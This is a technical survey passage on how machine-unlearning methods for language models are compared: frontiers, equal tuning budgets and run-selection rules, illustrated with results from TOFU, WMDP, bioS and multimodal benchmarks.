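For A, the area is $0.2\times(0.99+0.97+0.90+0.60)\approx0.69$. For B, it is $0.3\times0.95+0.2\times0.88+0.3\times0.84+0.15\times0.75\approx0.83$. B has the larger area, but the better objective depends on how much utility loss is acceptable:

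| Acceptable utility loss | Facts A can forget | Facts B can forget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 30 |
| 10% | 60 | 30 |
| 20% | 60 | 80 |
| 25% | 60 | 95 |

Each row is a matched comparison, like those that weight mixing and damage limits provide. Comparing one run of each objective could support either conclusion. A would look better on both measures if a paper reported only A3 and B2, but reporting only A5 and B4 would show equal forgetting with far less damage from B.

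### When curves cross

In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) extended dominance from single runs to whole frontiers. One frontier is better than another if, for every run on the second, some run on the first equals or dominates it, and the two frontiers are not identical. Frontiers that cross are incomparable. A larger area guarantees only that the other frontier isn't better, so B's 0.83 shows that A isn't better everywhere but doesn't show that B is. Zitzler and colleagues also proved that no finite set of scores, each computed from a single frontier, is always enough to determine whether one frontier is better than another.

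A score computed from both frontiers together can settle it. One such score is the smallest improvement, applied to both measures of every run of A, that would let A match or beat every run of B:

$$I(A,B)=\max_{b}\,\min_{a}\,\max(f_b-f_a,\;u_b-u_a)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ range over the runs on each frontier. In the example, A would have to improve by 20 percentage points to match B everywhere, mainly because of B4, and B would have to improve by 9 points to match A. If one of these numbers were zero or negative and the other positive, the objective with the zero or negative number would be better throughout. Both are positive, so the curves cross.

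Another remedy is to count only runs that keep a minimum amount of utility. With a minimum of 90%, A's area in the example is 0.57 and B's is about 0.29, which reverses the original order. *RULE* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to refuse, computed areas at minimum retain scores from 0.4 to 0.7. Its method had the largest area at every minimum, and the areas of gradient ascent and SimNPO dropped to zero once the minimum reached 0.6.

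Results on TOFU show how much the choice of limit can matter. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) measured how much forgotten content GPT-2 Medium still leaked, along with its perplexity on retained text, a measure of prediction error that should stay low. In one experiment, SELU left 92.9% leakage at a perplexity of 1.3, the paper's own GraphSU left 46.8% at 3.3, and GRU left 38.1% at 79.1. SELU therefore has the least leakage if perplexity may not exceed 2, GraphSU if it may not exceed 10, and GRU if there is no limit.

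### Seven methods and 2,400 settings

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, built frontiers for seven methods: gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL, RMU and their own PINT. Before a language model predicts a token, it condenses the preceding text into a vector at its last layer. A model can repeat a memorized answer only if these vectors carry information about the tokens that follow. PINT reduces that dependence on the forget set and holds the vectors in place on the retain set:

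$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PINT}}=\lambda\,\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{v}\Big\|\sum_{j:\,x_j=v}(\phi_j-\bar\phi)\Big\|^2+\mathcal{L}_R$$

Here $m$ is the number of positions in a batch, $x_j$ the next token at position $j$, $\phi_j$ a transformed version of the vector there, and $\bar\phi$ its average over all positions. If the vectors that precede "florist" all lie in one region, their deviations from the average have a large sum, and the model can predict "florist" from them. The sums are close to zero when the vectors before each token are spread out like all the others. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting in PINT.

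RMU also removes the dependence by pushing all the vectors toward one point. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that a small forget loss for RMU, measured at the last layer, implies a small forget loss for PINT. The reverse doesn't hold, because PINT lets the vectors remain different as long as the differences don't reveal the next token.

They compared the methods in eight settings:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | How they measured forgetting | Target |
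|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (three sizes) | 2, 10 or 20 fictitious authors | Word overlap on the trained questions | Retrained model |
| MUSE (news and books) | 889 BBC articles, or four Harry Potter books | Word overlap on questions about the text | Retrained model |
| WMDP (biology and cybersecurity) | Hazardous knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy | Guessing (25%) |
| Poisons | Random noise added to 48 training sequences | Statistical test for traces of the noise | No detectable trace |

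The search covered about 2,400 settings and took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. Within each benchmark, all methods used the same model, data, optimizer, batch size and training length. Shkabrii and colleagues started from published settings and widened the ranges until each method's runs extended from almost no change to the forgetting target. They also added values where small changes had a sharp effect. Methods got equal numbers of trials only on the poisons, with nine runs each.

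To make areas comparable across benchmarks, they rescaled both axes. With $F_0$ the original model's score on the forget set, $F^*$ the target and $U_0$ the original utility, a run with scores $F$ and $U$ lies at

$$f=\frac{F_0-F}{F_0-F^*},\qquad u=\frac{U}{U_0}$$

with both values capped at 1. On WMDP, they first subtracted the 25% expected from guessing from both utility scores. Their separate test of PINT on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model shows how this works. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, so $f=25.4/28\approx0.91$. MMLU fell from 75.2% to 75.0%, so $u=50.0/50.2\approx0.996$. A frontier with only this run would have an area of about 0.90.

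PINT's area averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90. In six of the eight settings, PINT had the best tradeoff or came within 1% of it. The average counts the three TOFU sizes as one value, leaving six values, so a lead of 0.05 amounts to 0.30 in total. Much of that may come from the poisons, where the gap was widest. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the original utility, compared with 63% for the best other method.

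Two methods can have similar areas but very different utility near the target, because the area gives equal weight to every level of forgetting. If a method keeps all its utility until it has done 95% of the required forgetting, and its utility then falls to 63%, its area is still 0.98. For someone who has to remove a fact completely, utility at the target matters more than the area.

The results on news articles are the most relevant to breadth because questions about the content are a held-out format, as in Jin and colleagues' tests. When Shkabrii and colleagues measured forgetting by whether the model could still reproduce the articles word for word, PINT matched the retrained model while keeping 91% of the model's utility, gradient ascent 83% and RMU 68%. When they measured it by questions, every method lost at least a third of the utility before it matched the retrained model, so even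 PINT did far more damage removing the facts than removing the wording.

Comparing frontiers accounts for unlearning strength, because unlearning harder with the same objective only moves the run along its curve. PINT's lead is therefore good evidence that objectives differ in the tradeoffs they can reach. It is weaker evidence that they differ in breadth at equal strength, because most of the forgetting scores don't separate breadth from forgetting of the trained text.

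### Forgetting an occupation but keeping a major

Shkabrii and colleagues built another test, bioS, to see whether a method can remove one fact about a person and keep another. They invented 1,024 people and gave each one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. Every combination of occupation and major belongs to exactly 16 people, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on these facts, using four wordings of each question, and kept two other wordings for testing.

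The model then had to forget the occupations of 256 people but retain their majors. For example, it had to forget that the fictitious Isabelle Naomi Ashton is a manager but retain that she studied physics. The retain set contained the majors of 256 people, half of whom were also in the forget set.

Both PINT and RMU brought accuracy on the occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the same people's majors fell from 99% to 97% with PINT, but to 19% with RMU, even after a search over layers and other settings. These are averages over three random seeds, and all the test questions used the held-out wordings.

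The gap is hard to attribute to a badly chosen unlearning strength. Both methods had forgotten the occupations almost completely, so RMU hadn't simply forgotten more of them than PINT. If strength were the cause, a gentler run should have removed the occupations while leaving the majors intact, but the search found no such run.

Missing retain data can't explain it either. Questions about majors in RMU's retain set made up half of the test, so accuracy would have stayed above 50% if RMU had protected those majors. Overall accuracy was 19%, which means RMU answered at most 38% of those questions correctly. Shkabrii and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to RMU collapsing the forget set's vectors to a single point, which leaves later layers with little information to distinguish a question about a person's job from one about the same person's degree.

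This is a difference in over-forgetting. Both methods' forgetting carried over to the new wordings of the occupation questions, so neither was too narrow, but RMU's also spread to facts it should have spared. The result covers only one small model, facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning, and one-token answers. The researchers who ran the test had also designed PINT.

### What can distort a frontier

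Adding runs can never lower a frontier. In the worked example, one more run of A that forgot 90 facts and kept 86% of utility would raise A's area from 0.69 to 0.83, the same as B's. That run could reflect a real strength of the objective or a lucky random seed, and a method with more runs has more chances to get either.

The improvement may disappear on new test questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned two simple classifiers, a random forest and a linear model, on credit records. They drew each frontier on one part of the data and checked it on another. Between 50 and 500 trials, the linear model's area rose from 0.58 to 0.63 on the data used to draw the frontier. On the new data it fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.59, even when they ignored the runs that turned out to be dominated. The better classifier also changed with the number of trials. It was the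 linear model after 50 and the random forest after 200, and the result was unclear after 500.

Shkabrii and colleagues seem to have used the same benchmark questions to choose the frontier runs and to score them, so all their areas are probably somewhat too high. It would be cleaner to choose the runs on one set of questions and score them on another.

Training on retained answers that are also in the utility test can inflate utility, as it did in the Challenger experiments. On TOFU, it raised the utility of NPO and UNDIAL above that of the original model. Capping utility at 100% removes only the excess above that level, so gains from this training can still hide real damage. PINT doesn't train on the answers, so the overlap probably favored the competing methods, although PINT does protect the examples used in the test. In SUITE, Peleg and colleagues avoid part of the problem by excluding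 from training the retain questions at five levels of distance from the topic.

A frontier also depends on the settings used to produce it. PINT's transformation of the vectors has a width setting, which a simple rule based on the data puts at about 100. When Shkabrii and colleagues fixed the width at 1, 5 or 10 instead, PINT forgot almost nothing at any of the learning rates and forgetting weights they tried. Someone who had fixed the width at 10 could have swept both the learning rate and the forgetting weight and still concluded that PINT doesn't work.

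Training length could have a similar effect on the rival methods. Outside the poison test, the comparison used only the final model from each run. Wang and colleagues had found that gradient ascent with a KL retain term did much better after two passes than after five, so earlier checkpoints might have raised some of the curves.

Sweeping only the loss weights can leave gaps in the curve. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) points out that minimizing a weighted sum of two losses can't reach every point on a frontier. B2 in the worked example is such a point. On a straight line from B1 to B4, utility at 50 forgotten facts is 90.6%, above B2's 88%, so no weighting of the two scores would rank B2 first. Real training rarely reaches an exact minimum, and varying the learning rate and number of steps may fill some of the gaps.

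### Putting held-out phrasings on the axis

Most frontiers measure forgetting with one standard wording of each question, and the choice of wording can change which method looks better. When Singh and colleagues removed knowledge of famous people from Phi-3 Mini, GradDiff scored 1.6% and JensUn 1.8% on word overlap with the forgotten answers. Under the worst of several wordings, with a language model as judge, the GradDiff model still revealed 22.1% of the answers and the JensUn model 6.1%. Two frontiers that coincide on the standard questions could therefore differ widely on held-out phrasings.

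Singh and colleagues came close to drawing a suitable frontier. For their historical facts, they plotted worst-case recovery under paraphrases not used in training against MMLU, repetitiveness and win rate. JensUn was on the best frontier in all three plots. But they varied only the retain weight, so each curve covers a small part of the trade-offs its objective can reach. The learning-rate sweeps on SUITE add reversed and indirect questions, but for only 25 facts.

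A full version would need three separate sets of phrasings: one for training, one for finding the frontier and one for the final scores. It would also need the right kinds of rephrasing, because some affect scores much more than others. When Singh and colleagues added fill-in-the-blank questions and hints to their 15 paraphrases, the worst-case score rose by at most one point for any method. Reversed questions had a much larger effect on RMU in the Challenger experiments.

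Cost is the main obstacle, because every run needs this evaluation, not just the best one. *Learning What to Forget* reports that one pass of its final evaluation, with paraphrases and a language model as judge, cost about $180, so the researchers tuned their methods with a cheaper substitute score. If one pass covers one model, judging 2,400 runs would cost about $430,000. Researchers could instead use a cheaper score for all the runs and judge only those on or near the frontier, but they might miss a run that does poorly on standard questions and is among the best on held-out ones.

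Tests like bioS don't need a judge, because the answer is always one of eight known tokens. But worst-case scoring is misleading on these tests. A model that guesses independently on 15 wordings will name the right occupation at least once for $1-(7/8)^{15}\approx87\%$ of people, so it would seem to have forgotten very little. Averaging over the wordings and comparing the result with the 12.5% expected from guessing is fairer.

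Even a perfect frontier of this kind, like any comparison at matched utility, would not show why an objective wins. To test the strong form of the strength hypothesis, researchers would also have to plot forgetting on the trained wording for the same runs and check whether the winner's lead is larger on the held-out wordings than on the trained wording.

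## Equal tuning budgets and the choice of which run to report

Extra runs can raise a frontier but never lower it, and a matched comparison uses each objective's best run within the limit. An objective that gets more trials therefore has more chances to look good, even if its loss function contributes nothing.

### What a longer search adds

Suppose that each trial of an objective gets a score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the best of $n$ trials is

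$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(s_1,\dots,s_n)\right]=\mu+m_n\sigma,\qquad m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\;n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The best score is $x$ when one of the $n$ trials scores $x$ and the other $n-1$ score less.

| Trials | 1 | 3 | 9 | 20 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
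| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Suppose two objectives are identical, and a trial of either makes the model forget 60 of 100 facts on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If a paper runs 3 trials of one and 27 of the other, the expected best results are about 67 and 76 facts, a gap caused entirely by the unequal number of trials.

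If scores vary because the settings vary, the best run really does forget more, and someone who copies its settings will benefit, but it is a mistake to credit the objective. If scores vary because of random seeds or a small test, the best run's advantage shrinks when someone repeats it. On a test of 25 facts, of which 30% are recoverable on average, chance gives a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points if whether each fact is recoverable varies independently between runs. The best of 27 such runs would look 18 points better than it is, and the best of 3 would look 8 points better.

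Giving both objectives the same number of trials removes this bias, but the winner can still depend on that number. Suppose A's trials average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and B's average 45 with a standard deviation of 10. A's expected best score is 5 points higher than B's after one trial and less than 1 point higher after three, but after 27 trials B leads by 65 to 60. A is the better choice for someone who can run only a few trials.

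Machine-learning researchers met this problem long before they began to study unlearning in language models. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2018) found that a properly tuned standard recurrent network beat newer designs. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared image generators and found that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. In one example, a neural network beat a simple linear classifier only when the budget exceeded about 10 trials.

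One random search is enough to draw such a curve. Sort its $N$ scores from worst, $s_{(1)}$, to best, $s_{(N)}$. The average best score over all possible subsets of $n$ trials is

$$\bar{s}_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,s_{(i)}$$

If five trials score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the curve is 30 for one trial, 40 for two, 45 for three, 48 for four and 50 for five. When Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect, they checked median trials, which serves a similar purpose with a single number.

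### Twenty-seven trials per method

Dorna and colleagues tried to equalize tuning when they compared eight methods at removing 20 TOFU authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They state that each method got 27 trials. The lists of settings they publish give slightly different totals:

| Method | Settings in the grid | Combinations | Learning rates (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, refusal training | 5 learning rates, 4 retain weights | 20 | 10 to 50 |
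| SimNPO | 3 learning rates, 2 values each of 3 other settings | 24 | 10 to 50 |
| NPO, AltPO, IdkDPO | 3 learning rates, 3 retain weights, 3 values of β | 27 | 10 to 50 |
| RMU | 3 learning rates, 3 coefficients, 3 layers | 27 | 10 to 50 |
| UNDIAL | 3 learning rates, 3 retain weights, 3 adjustment strengths | 27 | 10 to 300 |

IdkDPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. If trial scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected best score from 27 trials is only 0.13 standard deviations higher than from 20, so the unequal totals hardly matter.

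The ranges searched matter more than the number of trials, because a method can use all 27 trials without coming near a good setting. No method could use a learning rate below 1e-5, although GradDiff's best runs on the Challenger facts, with a different model, used 1e-6 or less. RMU's grid included only three coefficients (1, 10 and 100) and did not vary the retain weight.

### The same runs in two rankings

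For each method, Dorna and colleagues selected the run with the highest harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores. The harmonic mean of two scores $a$ and $b$ is $2ab/(a+b)$, which stays close to the lower score. They then ranked the selected runs both with and without a privacy score.

The privacy score comes from membership inference attacks, which are methods for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. The score is high if the attacks work about as well on the unlearned model as on a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

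| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Combined, with privacy | Combined, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
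| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranks first and GradDiff last when the ranking includes privacy, but without privacy GradDiff ranks first and SimNPO sixth. Both rankings use the same runs, so the reversal does not come from any change in training.

The ideal model, which never saw the authors, scores only 0.31 on forgetting because it can still guess parts of the answers. SimNPO's run almost matched it at 0.32. GradDiff's run went far past that level, making the true answers much less likely than they are under the ideal model. Refusal training caused almost no forgetting.

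SimNPO may rank first because of its grid. The selection rule ignored privacy and rewarded forgetting beyond the ideal level. Under that rule, the ideal model would score about 0.47, behind six of the eight methods. SimNPO's selected run scored 0.49, so none of its other runs scored higher. If the grid had included a stronger run that matched AltPO's forgetting and utility, the rule would have selected it. If that run's privacy score had also dropped to 0.06, SimNPO would have fallen from first place to about third, so a longer search could have lowered its rank.

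Similarly, GradDiff's last place doesn't show that GradDiff can't imitate the ideal model. One of its 20 runs may have come close, but the selection rule would have picked the run that forgot almost everything instead.

Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the selection because measuring it requires a retrained model and unseen data of the same kind, which a developer would not normally have. They also defend tuning on the forget set because it is the material the developer wants to erase. This is reasonable for the trained wording, but a paraphrase used to select runs no longer tests whether forgetting extends to phrasings that weren't used to train or select the model.

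### Selecting by exact text or by other phrasings

The next table shows how the selection rule alone can determine which objective seems to produce broader forgetting. It lists two runs of each objective on 100 facts, and the columns give the number of facts recoverable from each kind of question.

| Run (invented figures) | Trained wording | Paraphrases | Reversed questions | Retained accuracy |
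|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gentle | 5 | 50 | 60 | 58% |
| A, strong | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| B, gentle | 10 | 25 | 55 | 56% |
| B, strong | 0 | 22 | 50 | 49% |

Suppose researchers report the run with the highest retained accuracy minus the number of recoverable facts. If they measure recovery with the trained wording, they select A's gentle run (58 − 5 = 53) and B's strong run (49 − 0 = 49). Reversed questions then recover 60 facts after A and 50 after B, so B's unlearning seems to generalize better. If they measure recovery with paraphrases, they select A's strong run and B's gentle run. Reversed questions then recover 30 facts after A and 55 after B, which reverses the ranking.

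Scores on the trained wording can't separate runs that have already suppressed it. Among those runs, the rule favors the gentlest, which may be the one that forgets most narrowly. Selecting on paraphrases avoids this problem, though it may still favor an objective that handles rewording well and reversed questions badly. Selecting on the reversed questions would give the same two runs as paraphrases here, but the final scores would be too good, because the researchers would have picked the runs partly for their luck on those questions. The objective with more trials, or more variable results across trials, would benefit most.

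*Learning What to Forget* is an example of tuning on one kind of question and testing on another. It proposes ATWU, which learns during training how much each token in the forget set matters and concentrates the forget loss on tokens it can suppress without harming retained knowledge. The researchers tuned ATWU and competing methods on TOFU by extraction strength on the exact text, choosing the run with the largest gap between retained and forgotten answers. They then tested the selected models on paraphrases, presented alone and after examples from the retain set. A language model judged the responses, and the main score was the worst case over all attempts.

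The table gives results for removing 20 authors from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Objective | Exact text, forgotten | Exact text, retained | Selection score | Paraphrases, forgotten (worst case) | Paraphrases, retained (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.706 | 0.737 | 0.030 | 93.1% | 43.0% |
| GradDiff | 0.107 | 0.658 | 0.550 | 57.9% | 37.4% |
| NPO | 0.103 | 0.730 | 0.627 | 41.0% | 42.4% |
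| SimNPO | 0.106 | 0.738 | 0.632 | 57.4% | 41.1% |
| WGA | 0.062 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 46.6% | 39.3% |
| JensUn | 0.033 | 0.570 | 0.537 | 1.8% | 36.4% |
| ATWU | 0.035 | 0.753 | 0.717 | 14.5% | 40.3% |

JensUn has the lowest selection score of the six methods and by far the lowest recovery under paraphrases. Part of this success comes from damage to the model, whose text had become very repetitive and whose win rate was only 0.24. The selection rule did not measure fluency, so it could not penalize such a run. On the historical facts, JensUn made the model forget almost everything, and the win rate was close to 0.5.

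NPO and SimNPO are nearly matched. Their extraction strengths are close on both forgotten and retained answers, and their retained scores on paraphrases differ by 1.3 points. Yet paraphrases recover 41% of the forgotten answers after NPO and 57% after SimNPO. The strong form of the strength hypothesis predicts no such gap. The forget set has 400 questions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to a small sample.

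The same search could still have produced the gap by chance, because selecting on extraction strength doesn't favor SimNPO runs that forgot broadly over ones that forgot narrowly. The order also reverses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where recovery is 52% for NPO and 31% for SimNPO. At that size, SimNPO had suppressed the exact text more than NPO had, so the comparison is less well matched. With one final run per method, we can't conclude much from either result about whether the two objectives consistently differ.

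Extraction strength can also put refusal methods at a disadvantage, because the test supplies the opening words of the original answer, which bypasses the refusal. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a method that trains a preference for refusals scored 0.314 on exact text, compared with 0.129 for NPO, so it seemed to have forgotten much less. But under paraphrases it revealed fewer of the answers, 40% compared with 52% for NPO. Tuning a refusal method on this score favors settings that suppress the original wording, while refusing reliably does little to improve the score.

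Two careful benchmarks can therefore disagree. Dorna and colleagues used the same small model, the same 20 authors and largely the same code as *Learning What to Forget*. They found that GradDiff beats NPO by 0.87 to 0.69 with privacy left out of the score. In *Learning What to Forget*, GradDiff leaves more answers recoverable than NPO and retains less. The two searches covered different ranges and used different selection criteria, so they selected very different GradDiff runs.

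### Reusing settings on other models and forget sets

*Learning What to Forget* tuned in two stages because a full search on the larger model would have taken too much compute. On TOFU, it gave each method 50 trials on the 1-billion-parameter model, then moved the chosen settings to the 8-billion-parameter model and tried five learning rates. It used Bayesian optimization, which picks each new trial based on the scores so far, and started most methods from the settings recommended in earlier papers.

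Fifty trials search an objective with few settings more thoroughly than one with many. GradDiff has essentially two numerical settings, the learning rate and the ratio of its loss weights, because Adam cancels any factor common to both weights. A grid of fifty trials would cover about seven values of each. SimNPO has two more settings, so the same number of trials would cover fewer than three values of each. Bayesian optimization reduces this problem by concentrating trials on promising regions, but doesn't remove it.

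In the longer search, RMU reduced the larger model's worst-case score under paraphrases from 99.5% to 12.8%, while the retained score dropped by only about 1% of its original value. *Learning What to Forget* measures net success as the percentage reduction in the worst-case score minus the percentage lost on retained questions. On this measure, RMU reached 85.9, behind only ATWU's 91.7 and JensUn's 88.3, although Wang and colleagues had found RMU among the weaker methods on TOFU.

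The paper attributes much of this sensitivity to the layer RMU targets. Wang and colleagues had already tried 21 combinations of layer and coefficient, so the learning rate may matter too. RMU's selected rate was 0.00022, at least seven times that of any other method on the same model. The search for RMU's settings may not have found the best ones, because the chosen layer, 4, was the earliest allowed and the chosen rate was close to the highest allowed.

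This weakens the case that RMU's objective makes forgetting narrow, since the Challenger sweep kept RMU's layer and coefficient fixed. However, the TOFU test contains reworded questions but no reversed ones, on which RMU did worst.

Settings that work for one forget set can fail on another. The researchers tuned only on the largest TOFU forget set, with 20 authors, and reused the settings on the smaller ones. On the larger model, JensUn's net score was 88.3 with both 20 and 10 authors, but zero with 2, where it had hardly forgotten anything. On the smaller model, settings that worked with 20 authors cut the model's retained score from 42.9% to 1.1% with 10. With a fixed number of passes, a smaller forget set means fewer training steps, so a ranking on the smaller sets partly reflects which methods' settings happen to transfer.

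For the RWKU test of 10 famous people, the researchers ran a new search of 20 trials, each lasting one pass, with the learning rate fixed. They then tried five learning rates in full runs of five passes. The retain weight selected for NPO was 34 times the forget weight on TOFU, but on RWKU the selected forget weight was about 8 times the retain weight. Short trials may favor heavy forget weights because a run has to forget quickly to score well, and five passes at the same weights may then do too much damage. NPO lost 39% of its retained score on RWKU, compared with 5% on TOFU's largest forget set.

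The selected learning rates for GradDiff and the refusal method on RWKU were also close to the lowest allowed, which suggests that both methods might have done better with lower rates. The refusal method reduced recovery by 12% and the retained score by 17%, so by the paper's measure it was worse than no unlearning.

New methods also benefit from tuning during their development, which trial counts leave out. ATWU's selected settings on TOFU are all round numbers, such as 0.5, 3 and 7, while its rivals' are values like 1.28 and 4.39, so the researchers had probably found ATWU's settings while developing it. They also fixed several of its other constants in advance. The rivals' recommended settings were developed in earlier papers, but often for other models and data.

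### Unequal budgets for multimodal models

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, compared ten unlearning methods for models that handle both images and text. Like Dorna and colleagues, they used fixed grids, but tried between 3 and 27 configurations per method, 150 in total. They selected each method's run by the average of its forgetting and utility scores. The table adds that average, calculated from the published scores.

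| Method | Configurations | Forgetting | Utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.554 |
| GradDiff | 9 | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.591 |
| UNDIAL | 27 | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.588 |
| MIP-Editor | 27 | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.584 |
| MMUnlearner | 9 | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.575 |
| RMU | 27 | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.568 |
| NPO | 27 | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.566 |
| MANU | 3 | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.562 |
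| Gradient ascent with KL | 9 | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.543 |
| SMFA | 9 | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.430 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.420 |

Methods with more settings have larger grids, which is defensible because a method with one setting may need only a few trials. GradDiff also won with 9 configurations, so a large budget did not decide the top place. But the seven methods that improved on the original model lie within 0.029 of one another. If each method's results had a standard deviation of 0.025 across trials, running 27 trials instead of 3 would improve the best result by about that much on average. MANU's seventh place, with 3 configurations, is therefore weak evidence about the method.

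The table has a different fault at the bottom, where three methods scored below the model that had not unlearned anything. At a low enough learning rate, the two methods that use gradient ascent would leave the model almost unchanged and score about 0.554, so a search that included such a rate could not have ended much lower. Plain gradient ascent used only learning rates of 1e-5, 2e-5 and 3e-5, and even its best run scored zero on six of seven general tests. Its last place shows that those rates were too high for it, and older gradient-ascent methods had improved a great deal when Wang and colleagues tuned them.

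An average can also hide damage in the winning run. On one group of retained people, GradDiff's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 37% to less than 1%. The rule still selected this run because its strong forgetting score offset the drop.

Chen and colleagues selected and scored the runs on the same questions, including a test set meant to be held out from unlearning. They acknowledge that the results may be optimistic and treat small differences as descriptive. They didn't use their robustness tests, such as quantization and altered images, to select runs, so those scores are a fairer check on the chosen runs.

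The three tuned benchmarks differ in almost every part of their protocols:

| | Dorna and colleagues | *Learning What to Forget* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials per method | 20 to 27 | 55 on TOFU, 25 on RWKU | 3 to 27 |
| Search | Fixed grid | Bayesian, then learning rate only | Fixed grid |
| Selection score | Forgetting and utility | Extraction strength on TOFU, word overlap on RWKU | Forgetting and utility |
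| Main final score | Adds privacy | Judged answers to paraphrases | Adds robustness |

### Selecting by the wrong kind of utility

A search can also go wrong if it measures utility on questions too far from the forgotten subject. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) adds two tests to WMDP, Li and colleagues' benchmark of hazardous knowledge. One has 100 harmless expert questions closely related to each hazardous subject. The other takes the highest accuracy on the hazardous questions across several jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model reveal what it normally withholds. The paper's main comparison gives one result per method for each model and subject.

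These are some of the results for biology:

| Model and method | Hazardous, asked directly | Hazardous, best jailbreak | MMLU | Related harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
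| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 67% |

Zephyr lost half of its accuracy on the related questions after RMU. If researchers selected runs by direct questions and MMLU, RMU would look almost harmless, with a loss of about one point. A rule based on the related questions would probably have selected a run with weaker unlearning.

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO score nearly the same on direct questions and on both measures of utility, but jailbreaks recover far more after SimNPO. Utility loss doesn't explain this gap either. However, some of these scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing and can't fall much further, so RMU could have unlearned more strongly without scoring lower on direct questions. It may also have benefited from settings its creators had developed for this benchmark.

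The cybersecurity results suggest that the methods did not all get the same number of runs. On Llama, NPO and SimNPO each have the same MMLU score for biology and cybersecurity, so each method apparently used one unlearned model for both subjects. RMU must have used separate models, because its MMLU scores are 40.2% for biology and 23.0% for cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity model had the lowest jailbreak score of any method in that subject, at 26.6%, so selecting by jailbreak resistance alone would rank it first even though its MMLU score was below random guessing.

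### What a paper should state about its tuning

Readers can judge how fairly a paper tuned its methods only if it reports the search as well as the winning run. These details would have settled most of the doubts about the comparisons above:

| Detail to report | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| Trials, seeds and saved checkpoints per method, including runs made while developing the new one | Whether one method simply had more chances |
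| The range of every setting and the value selected | Whether the best value lies at the edge of its range, as RMU's layer did |
| The model, forget set and number of passes used for tuning | Whether the final test depends on settings chosen for something else |
| The selection score and the questions behind it | Whether the rule favored narrow, excessive or garbled forgetting |
| Separate phrasings for training, selection and the final test | Whether the held-out phrasings were really held out |
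| The unmodified model's selection score | Whether a method did worse than no unlearning |
| Any choice made by hand | Whether the same rule applied to every method |
| The median trial and the expected best score at smaller budgets | Whether the advantage depends on a long search |

*Learning What to Forget* chose one competing method's RWKU run by hand, using the second-best trial because the top-scoring one had forgotten too little. That was probably the better choice, and readers can judge it because the paper lists both trials' scores.
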